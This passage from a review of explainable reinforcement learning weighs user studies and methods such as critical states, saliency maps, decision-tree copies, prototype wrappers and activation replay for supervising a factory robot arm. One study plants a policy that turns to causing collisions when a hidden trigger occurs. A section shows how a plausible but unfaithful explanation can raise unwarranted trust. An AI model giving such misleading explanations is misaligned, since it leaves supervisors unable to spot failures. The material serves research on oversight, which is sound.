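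Across the seven scenes where the choice of action mattered, participants who saw critical states were also less inclined than the comparison groups to take over from either policy. Huang and colleagues conclude that critical states increase trust and make it better calibrated, meaning that it matches what the policy can do. But fewer takeovers are an improvement only where the policy would have succeeded. The worse policy fails in at least two of the seven scenes, and leaving it in control there would be a mistake.

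Suppose the co-worker watches the inspection arm through 20 risky moments, and the arm would fail in four of them. The table compares two ways an explanation could halve her takeovers.

| | Takeovers when the arm would fail (of 4) | Needless takeovers (of 16) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the explanation | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Afterwards, better calibrated | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Afterwards, only more trusting | 2 | 6 | 8 |

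In the last row she takes control half as often in both kinds of moment, so she misses two failures and is no better at recognising them. The driving result probably reflects both effects. More trust alone would not help people tell the policies apart, so they had learned something. But knowing which policy is worse is easier than knowing when it will fail. The analysis combined the seven scenes, so its main result does not show whether people took control in the right ones.

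It is also unclear what participants noticed. Two of the worse policy's critical states were spurious, but spurious states had made little difference in Pong. The worse policy's critical states also showed simpler traffic on average, which may have made it look less capable. The experiment compared only two policies, so it can't separate the effects of these two differences.

### Choosing clips and adding heat maps

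*Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) tested critical states and saliency maps together. In the study, 133 online participants watched clips of three Pac-Man agents trained with different rewards. Half saw clips of critical states chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and the others saw clips drawn at random from recorded play, which mostly show common situations. Half of each group also saw a green saliency map laid over the video.

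For each pair of agents, participants chose which one should play on their behalf and earned a bonus if they picked the better player. In a separate task, they selected the objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy. The table shows the average results, and higher object scores are better.

| Clips | Saliency map | Chose the better agent | Object score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 54% | 1.50 |
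| Random | Yes | 65% | 0.73 |
| Critical states | No | 70% | 2.50 |
| Critical states | Yes | 71% | 2.55 |

Guessing would give 50% in the first task. Without saliency maps, critical states significantly improved results in both tasks. In two earlier experiments by Amir and Amir, with 40 and 48 participants, clips of critical states also helped people choose the better of two Ms. Pac-Man agents.

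Saliency maps brought no significant improvement in either task. The rise from 54% to 65% came closest to significance (*p* = 0.062). The object score fell by half when the maps accompanied random clips, but the tests could detect only improvements, so they don't show whether this drop was more than chance. People who saw critical states with maps described the agents' strategies somewhat better than people who saw them without (*p* = 0.088), mainly because they noticed that the agents responded to the area around Pac-Man.

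The results were weak partly because people made little use of the maps. Fewer than a third of the reasons they gave in the object task mentioned the green highlighting. Some participants found it hard to follow in a moving picture, so a still map might have worked better. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) combined maps with bars showing the types of reward an agent expected. Among 124 participants, only those who had both maps and bars understood the agent significantly better than those with no explanation.

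### Predicting the next action

Predicting a robot's next action is more directly useful to a person working beside it than choosing between two policies. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) describes a common way to test such predictions. Participants watch an agent make 14 decisions. They guess each decision before it happens, then see the agent's choice and the explanation. The explanation therefore helps only if participants learn something from it that applies to later decisions. According to Huber and colleagues, experiments of this kind by Anderson's and Iyer's groups found no clear advantage for saliency maps.

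People can also predict actions from common sense. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, guarded against this by disguising the tasks. In one task, a taxi robot avoids mud and seeks out recharging stations, but participants saw only yellow squares and green hexagons, so they had to learn what the robot avoided from its behaviour. Narayan reports that people remembered a policy better over time if they had looked at incorrect demonstrations, corrected them and explained their reasoning in words. This suggests that the co-worker might learn more by predicting and correcting the arm's actions than by watching a perfect demonstration.

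### What is the agent trying to do?

Towers and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal a policy's goal. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with a different goal: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as quickly as possible. One hundred online participants answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, choosing from the four goals. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

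| Explanation | Correct goal | Average rating of own understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video clip from a similar situation in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of expected rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence stating the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

With SARFA, which highlights what makes the chosen action preferable to others, people identified the agent's goal no better than by guessing. But their answers were not random, and the most common one was wrong for every goal. When the agent was trying to lose a life, for example, 37 of 100 answers gave its goal as eating dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that the features people consider important for a goal differ from those the network relies on, so a map can consistently lead people to the wrong goal.

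The test favours video clips, because a goal becomes visible over a sequence of actions and SARFA explains only one action. SARFA maps did help the chess players whom Puri and colleagues tested, but their task was to find a good move rather than identify a goal. The reward charts had modest success because losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the sign of the rewards. Their accuracy for the other three goals was close to guessing.

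People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They were confident or very confident in 47% of their answers with SARFA, but only 24% of those answers were correct. They felt they understood the sentence about the next action almost as well as the video clip, although they identified the goal about half as often with the sentence. A factory that chose explanations by asking its staff which were clearest might well choose the sentence.

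Participants using the next-action sentence also chose survival 144 times, eating dots 111 times and losing a life only 86 times, although each answer was correct equally often. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent has a sensible goal. This preference would be dangerous in a supervisor, who most needs to recognise when a policy has learned something absurd.

### Asking for particular clips

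A fixed set of clips may not contain the one a person needs. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, let people request clips by choosing predicates from menus, such as "lane 1" or "behind a car". The user describes how a clip should begin and end, and what should be true in between. The program turns this into a formula that can express the order of events, for example

(lane 1 ∧ behind) ∧ X(behind U lane 4)

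This selects clips in which the agent starts in lane 1 behind a car and stays behind a car until it reaches lane 4. X means "from the next step" and U means "until". The program reads recorded runs forwards to find where a match ends, then backwards to find where it begins.

In a first study, laypeople learned to match queries with clips and descriptions. On four of six questions, they were right about 90% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In a second study, 13 graduate students looked for a fault the researchers had planted. A simulated car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen. Then a different policy took over and tried to cause collisions. Four of the eight students who used the query system identified the exact trigger, compared with one of the five who browsed a fixed list of critical-state clips.

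These groups are too small for a statistical comparison, and one of the researchers sat with every participant. How the students searched is more informative. Four of the five with fixed clips included the exact trigger in their first guesses, but three of those four then abandoned it for a vaguer answer. They couldn't request the clips they needed to test it, and they complained that some clips showed the moments before a crash but not what caused it. Students with the query system could ask to see the car above another car in a different lane and check whether it still drove normally. Six of the eight revised their first guesses, and four of those six ended up with a better answer.

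The co-worker could use such a system to see every recorded time the scrap chute was full. But she would have to word her requests carefully, because if she asks for clips that start with a cracked part arriving and end with the arm lifting it, she will see only successes. One student made a similar mistake, expecting to challenge the agent and perhaps see it fail.

### High scores with an inaccurate graph

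*xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) adds two numbers to each node of a policy graph, the expected reward and the risk of breaking a safety rule. Two additional networks estimate these numbers without changing the policy. In the user study, 270 participants watched videos of an agent steering around obstacles in a simulator, including runs in which an attacker replaced some of its actions. They then answered questions about what the agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would reach its goal safely.

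| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected agents | Correct answers, agents with a safety mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers for single states | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Graph | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Graph with numbers | 60.4% | 77.4% |

The graph seems to help more than the numbers, though the paper reports no significance tests. Everyone watched the videos and every group received an explanation, so the results don't show how many questions people could have answered from the videos alone.

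The graphs' low accuracy is more troubling. For the agents with a safety mechanism, the graphs correctly predicted only 32% to 34% of individual actions. Participants who saw the graph with numbers still answered 72% to 81% of the questions about these agents correctly, so people can do well on general questions with a graph that gets most individual actions wrong. The graph may describe the agent's overall course well enough, but a co-worker who used a similar graph to predict the arm's next move would often be wrong.

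### From online games to the factory floor

All these experiments with explanations used games or simulators, and most participants were recruited online. An operator knows the task, which should help her notice a missing critical state, and she has a stronger reason to pay attention than a participant offered a ten-cent bonus. Training may also matter. In Huber and colleagues' study, people with a background in AI chose the better agent more often when they had saliency maps, but each group had only four or five such people, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

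Huang and colleagues' participants judged still scenes with no moving car to control. An operator may watch an arm work correctly for hours and then have a second or two to react. The percentages from these studies are therefore a poor guide to how many failures she would catch. The advantage of critical states over random clips is more likely to hold in such work, because rare situations are as easy to miss on a conveyor belt as in Pac-Man. The poor results for saliency maps are less certain to apply to an engineer who can study one map for an hour.

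Studies of human takeovers show what an explanation would have to improve. In *MILE* (2025), people supervised a physical robot and could take control at any time, and did so about 30–40% of the time. The study used their takeovers for training and did not test explanations. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people experienced in remote control supervised simulated robots and tended to step in when progress had stalled. By then the trouble has usually begun, so an explanation would be most useful if it prompted people to act earlier. The participants' actions were better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, so even a well-timed takeover may not help.

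Habibian and colleagues found that showing people what a physical robot arm had learned improved both the interaction and the teaching. But their participants were guiding the arm by hand while it learned, so they could correct a misunderstanding with another demonstration, which a co-worker supervising a finished policy can't do.

### How an unfaithful explanation can raise trust

Suppose again that the arm responds to shadows, and that a language model explains every lift with "the part is cracked". The explanation fits what the co-worker knows about good inspection, so she watches the arm less closely. But she has learned nothing about the network, and any other arm with the same explanation would have reassured her just as much. Ehsan and colleagues' participants responded to human-sounding reasons in much the same way.

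This would count as a success on a trust rating, and might also count as one on a prediction test with ordinary parts if cracks and wide shadows usually occur together. To detect the problem, researchers need situations where the explanation implies a different action from the one the policy takes. They could move the lamp so that uncracked parts cast wide shadows, then ask people what the arm will do. Anyone who believes the explanation will expect the arm to let these parts pass. If people given the explanation predict less accurately than people without it, the explanation has misled them.

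Researchers can also test explanations by planting faults in a policy, because they then know the right answer. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) used normal and deliberately flawed game agents and asked non-experts which objects each one pays attention to. If a flaw changes what an agent responds to, a faithful explanation should lead to different answers for the normal and flawed agents. Another test is to give some participants an explanation from a different policy, such as a saliency map from a network with random weights. If the substitute raises trust as much as the real map does, the increase doesn't come from anything the map shows about the policy.

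A larger experiment is needed to test whether an explanation makes supervision safer. Some participants would supervise a reliable arm and others a faulty one, with either a faithful or an unfaithful explanation. The researchers would count missed failures and needless takeovers separately. A faithful explanation should reduce needless takeovers of the reliable arm and missed failures by the faulty one. If an unfaithful explanation makes people take over both arms less often, it has only made them more trusting. Huang and colleagues' driving experiment compared a better policy with a worse one but included no misleading explanations, so it can't show how much of the drop in takeovers any plausible set of pictures would have produced.

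## Can a post-hoc explanation be a faithful account of the policy?

A post-hoc explanation can be faithful about a limited question, such as whether covering a label changes what the arm does. It is much more doubtful that one can be faithful about the whole policy, because an explanation simpler than the network has to leave something out, and networks that work differently inside can behave identically in every test.

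### "Explanations must be wrong"

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should build readable models for such decisions instead of explaining unreadable ones. Her examples come mostly from criminal justice and medicine. By "explanation" she means a separate model that replicates most of the original's behaviour. The argument runs as follows:

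1. If an explanation were completely faithful to what the original model computes, it would equal the original.
2. In that case the original would itself be readable, and nobody would need a separate explanation.
3. An explanation of an unreadable model must therefore differ from it, and may misrepresent it for some inputs.
4. The user doesn't know which inputs those are.
5. She therefore cannot trust the explanation, or the model it is supposed to explain.

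For example, an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time.

The third step is true of the computation but not always of the behaviour. If the inspection arm lifts exactly those parts that are longer than 20 cm, a one-sentence description predicts every lift, even though nobody can follow the network's calculation. A network that works from camera images is unlikely to behave this simply, but a description of behaviour isn't false just because it is simple. The last step is also too strong, because a poor explanation doesn't make an arm that has passed a thousand trials any less reliable.

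Rudin also objects that an explanation can agree with a model's predictions at a high rate and still use different features from the model. Models that predict whether someone will be arrested again typically use age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in her data, so an explanation based on race could match the predictions fairly well even if the model never uses race. She suggests calling such explanations "summaries of predictions". The name would also fit Hayes and Shah's template sentences, which summarise a log of the robot's actions.

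### Exact answers and measured errors

Many post-hoc signals are measurements of the policy rather than copies of it. The statement "Blurring the label in this frame moves the command by 2 mm" is exactly true if the program has measured the change correctly, even though it leaves out nearly everything about the policy. A true statement may still be of little use. Rudin shows saliency maps from an image classifier that look essentially the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", so they can't explain why the network would choose either label.

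An exact answer can also cover a whole task. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, checked neural-network policies for a simulated taxi that must deliver passengers before it runs out of fuel. Their program queries the network for its action in the starting state, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this for each new state until it has covered all the states the taxi can reach. It then calculates the probability that the taxi completes five jobs, which was exactly 1 for 82 of the 100 policies.

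The result describes the original network, so Rudin's argument about copies doesn't apply. But the method needs a complete model of the environment with a manageable number of states (the taxi's world had 72,064), and nobody has such a model for camera images of a busy conveyor belt.

When engineers can't get exact answers, they can still measure how often an explanation is wrong, and they can often find out where. Suppose a sentence predicts the arm's action correctly 90% of the time. An engineer sorts the errors and finds that the sentence is right for 99% of small parts, which make up 80% of the parts the arm handles, but for only 54% of large ones. The co-worker now knows to ignore the sentence for large parts, which weakens the fourth step of Rudin's argument.

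If the sentence makes no errors in 300 independent tests, its true error rate is probably below 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). This limit holds only for situations like those in the tests. It is little guide to the error rate after the factory installs new lamps or starts making a different part. Rudin's objection still applies to these unfamiliar situations.

### Policies that agree until the scene changes

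Evidence underdetermines an explanation when it also fits other explanations. Suppose a robot arm drops faulty parts into a tray that has always stood in the same place. One policy finds the tray in the camera image and moves there. Another has learned to move to that spot, whatever is there. While the tray stays put, both policies produce the same recordings, and a program that generates explanations from the recordings would write the same sentences about both. If somebody moves the tray 30 cm, the policy that looks for the tray still drops parts into it, while the other drops them on the floor.

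Gross and colleagues found this kind of divergence among their taxi policies. They had trained all 100 by behaviour cloning on the same data, changing only the random seed. The 82 successful policies behaved identically on the five-job task, but their gradients ranked the inputs' importance differently. Fuel ranked above the taxi's horizontal position in some policies and below it in others. The researchers then tested five policies with different rankings on more jobs. The table shows the probability of completing all the jobs.

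| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |

This is clear evidence that policies can behave identically on one task and differently on a slightly longer one. It is weaker evidence about the explanations, because Gross and colleagues did not test whether the rankings predict which policy fails first. They also averaged the gradients over all the states in the training data, including states that the taxis never reach in the five-job task. Some of the rankings differ only in the order of two neighbouring inputs.

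More tests can distinguish policies that act differently in some scene, but no behavioural test can distinguish two policies that take the same action in every possible scene, just as no value of *x* distinguishes (*x* + 1)² from *x*² + 2*x* + 1. The difference between two such policies matters to an engineer who plans to edit or retrain the network, since they may respond differently to the same change. Someone who only wants to know what the behaviour depends on can ignore it, because the behaviour depends on the same things in both policies.

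People can also alter a network so that its explanations change while its behaviour stays nearly the same.

### Copying the network into a decision tree

If the trouble is that the network is unreadable, a factory could run something readable in its place. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, presented VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a network:

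1. Run the network (or, in later rounds, the latest tree) and record the states it visits.
2. Add these states to a collection, each paired with the action the network would take there.
3. Draw a training sample from the collection, favouring states where *V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*) is large.
4. Train a new tree on the sample and repeat. After the last round, keep the best tree.

The score in the third step resembles Amir and Amir's best-minus-worst gap. The tree therefore makes fewer mistakes in the states where mistakes do the most harm, and it can be smaller. To play Atari Pong perfectly, VIPER needed 769 nodes, while an older method without the weighting needed 7,967.

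| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The tree and the network can earn equal reward while taking different actions. Their inputs also differ in Atari Pong, where the network receives the screen image and the tree receives positions and speeds extracted from it.

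The main benefit of a tree is that a program can prove things about it. In simplified Pong, a solver found that the paddle controlled by the tree could oscillate and miss when the ball started near the edge of the screen. Bastani and colleagues added a node that made the tree take a safer action there, then proved that the tree never loses. The original network did not have this fault, and they note that they cannot know whether it has others. A proof about the tree therefore helps the co-worker only if the tree controls the arm.

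The drawbacks of copying a network's policy into a decision tree grow with the difficulty of the task. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people cannot work through a VIPER tree with many nodes by hand. According to *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021), a tree that approximates the network badly also performs badly at the task. Milani and colleagues add that a copy may fail in novel situations because it has learned only from the states in its training runs.

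*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports that, for decisions that deeply affect people's lives, Rudin would allow a black box only if its user can prove that no readable model is similarly accurate. By that standard, nobody should use a network to balance the pole, since a three-node tree earns the same reward. A camera-guided arm is a harder case because, as Rudin accepts, deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision. She still thinks designers can build some readability into deep vision models without losing accuracy.

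### Comparing a scene with familiar examples

One way to build an explanation into the policy is to make the policy compare each new scene with examples people recognise. Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023) do this in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* with a prototype wrapper, which fits around an existing network and forces it to use such examples, or prototypes, in its decisions.

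*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Heterogeneous Energy Storage Systems* (2023) describes how engineers train such a wrapper for an energy-storage controller. They keep the trained network's encoder, which turns the state into a list of numbers, and choose recognisable states as prototypes. They also set by hand how much each prototype counts towards each part of the action. A small additional network then learns to compare the current state with the prototypes so that the weighted similarities reproduce the original policy's actions:

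*a*ₖ = Σ *W*ₖ · sim(*z*ₖ, *p*ₖ)

Here *a*ₖ is one component of the action, *z*ₖ is the current state, *p*ₖ is a prototype and *W*ₖ is its weight. Suppose the inspection arm has two prototypes for lifting, a cracked part with weight 1 and a sound part with weight −1. If the current image has a similarity of 0.9 to the cracked part and 0.3 to the sound one, lifting scores 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

The similarities are part of the calculation that produces the action, so reporting them is faithful to the wrapped policy. But this is no longer a post-hoc explanation of the original policy, because the wrapper has replaced the last part of the network. The encoder also remains unreadable, so the co-worker can see that the part was scored as similar to a cracked one, but not whether the similarity comes from the crack, the shadow or the colour of the belt. She would need the same interventions as before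 to find out.

Kenny and colleagues report that, in a user study, people with prototype wrappers calibrated their trust better and performed better at the task than people with standard explanations or none. However, choosing the prototypes takes expert time, and Vamshi and Yang (2026) note in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* that the choices are hard to scale up and often inconsistent between environments. A version that learned its prototypes together with the task performed noticeably worse than the original network.

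Vamshi and Yang instead choose the prototypes before training the wrapper. Their program groups the encoded states from recorded runs by action and picks one real state to represent each group. In preliminary experiments on standard simulated tasks, the results matched those of hand-picked prototypes. But one example per action may be too few for an arm that lifts parts for several reasons.

### Replaying activations from another task

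Researchers can also study the activations of an unmodified policy, the numbers that its layers compute while processing an input. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tests five VLAs in simulation to see whether they move towards the object they see or follow a route tied to where the object stood in training.

They recorded the activations during a successful run of one task. They then started a different task in a different scene and, at every step, overwrote activations in the network with the recorded ones. In π0.5, they did this in layers 16 and 17 of the part that generates movements. They reasoned that if the recorded activations represented an idea such as "pick up the cup", the robot should apply it to the new scene, but if the activations represented a route, the robot should go where the object had been in the old scene.

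π0.5 followed the old task's movements 99.6% of the time over 1,968 runs, and its success at the new task fell to 2.6%. Random activations of the same size also disrupted the robot, but its movements then resembled the old task's only about as often as chance (45.5% in 200 runs). The effect was much weaker in two of the other models, at 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA. X-VLA reached 99.8%, but this figure leaves out the 60% of steps on which its movements were about equally close to both tasks.

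Grant and colleagues repeated the test with π0.5 on a real UR10e arm. When the arm was told to put a soft toy in a bowl but given activations from a block-stacking task, it went for the blocks in all 26 runs. With the two tasks swapped, it followed the activations in 18 of 26 runs. Without replayed activations, it never performed the task it hadn't been told to do. The researchers also moved the object from the recorded task by 10–15 cm. With replayed activations, the arm went to the object's recorded position in all 50 trials.

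The replay is weak evidence for the conclusion that π0.5's movements are bound to coordinates. It overwrites the output of layer 17, which is the last of the 18 layers that generate movements (numbered from 0). This leaves almost no computation that could take the new scene into account, so even a policy that normally locates objects well would probably repeat the old movements. On the real arm, π0.5 went to the moved object when its activations were not replaced.

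Moving objects without editing the activations is a better test, and anyone with the robot and a ruler could run a version of it. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark in which small changes in object position reduced the success rate of OpenVLA and an earlier model, π0, to zero, while π0.5 succeeded at most 38% of the time. These results suggest that the models do rely heavily on familiar positions.

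### Does looking inside avoid these problems?

Rudin's problem also applies to reading activations, because people still need a simplified account of thousands of numbers. Grant and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a small set of active features that people can try to name. One version averaged the activations over the 50 positions in π0.5's planned sequence of movements. It captured more than 95% of the variation in the activations it was trained on but evidently missed something essential, because success fell from 89.9% to 3.3% when the researchers put its output back into the network.

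Activations can also contain information that the policy hardly uses. A simple classifier applied to a model's late layers could identify the kind of instruction the model had received with over 99% accuracy. Yet π0.5 completed a task in 29 of 30 trials when the instruction told it *not* to. An engineer who looked only at the activations might wrongly conclude that the robot would obey.

Examining activations makes underdetermination less severe, since they might differ between the policy that sees the tray and the one that remembers its position. But different accounts of the activations can still fit the same experiments. Grant and colleagues accept that their results fit both coordinates fixed in the workspace and coordinates relative to the scene. Shifting the whole simulated world together could distinguish the two, but they did not try it.

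### What each signal can support

A signal that passes a suitable test supports a claim about the conditions of that test.

| Signal | Test | Claim it can then support |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Several kinds of edit to bright and dark regions change the output as the map predicts | In these frames, the output depends on the bright regions under these edits |
| Critical states | Altered actions do more harm there than at random steps | In these runs, the outcome was especially sensitive to such changes at these steps |
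| Template sentence | It has low error rates on new runs | The sentence predicts the action with these error rates under similar conditions |
| Language model's explanation | People predict new actions better with it than without it | The explanation helps predict this policy in such situations; its stated causes need separate interventions |
| Decision-tree copy | It agrees with the network on new states | The tree predicts the network at this rate; proofs apply only to the tree |
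| Prototype wrapper | It performs the task as well as the original network | The wrapped policy computes its action from these similarities |
| Replayed activations | They change behaviour as predicted, and random ones don't | These activations can control this behaviour in the tested scenes |

"The arm looks for cracks" is a stronger claim than any in the table. To support something closer to it, an engineer could combine the earlier tests with moved cracks, pencil lines and a shifted lamp. If the arm still chose correctly, she could tell the co-worker, "In 200 runs with these parts, the arm lifted the cracked ones and let the others pass, wherever the mark or the lamp was." She would have to test again before saying the same about a new kind of part.
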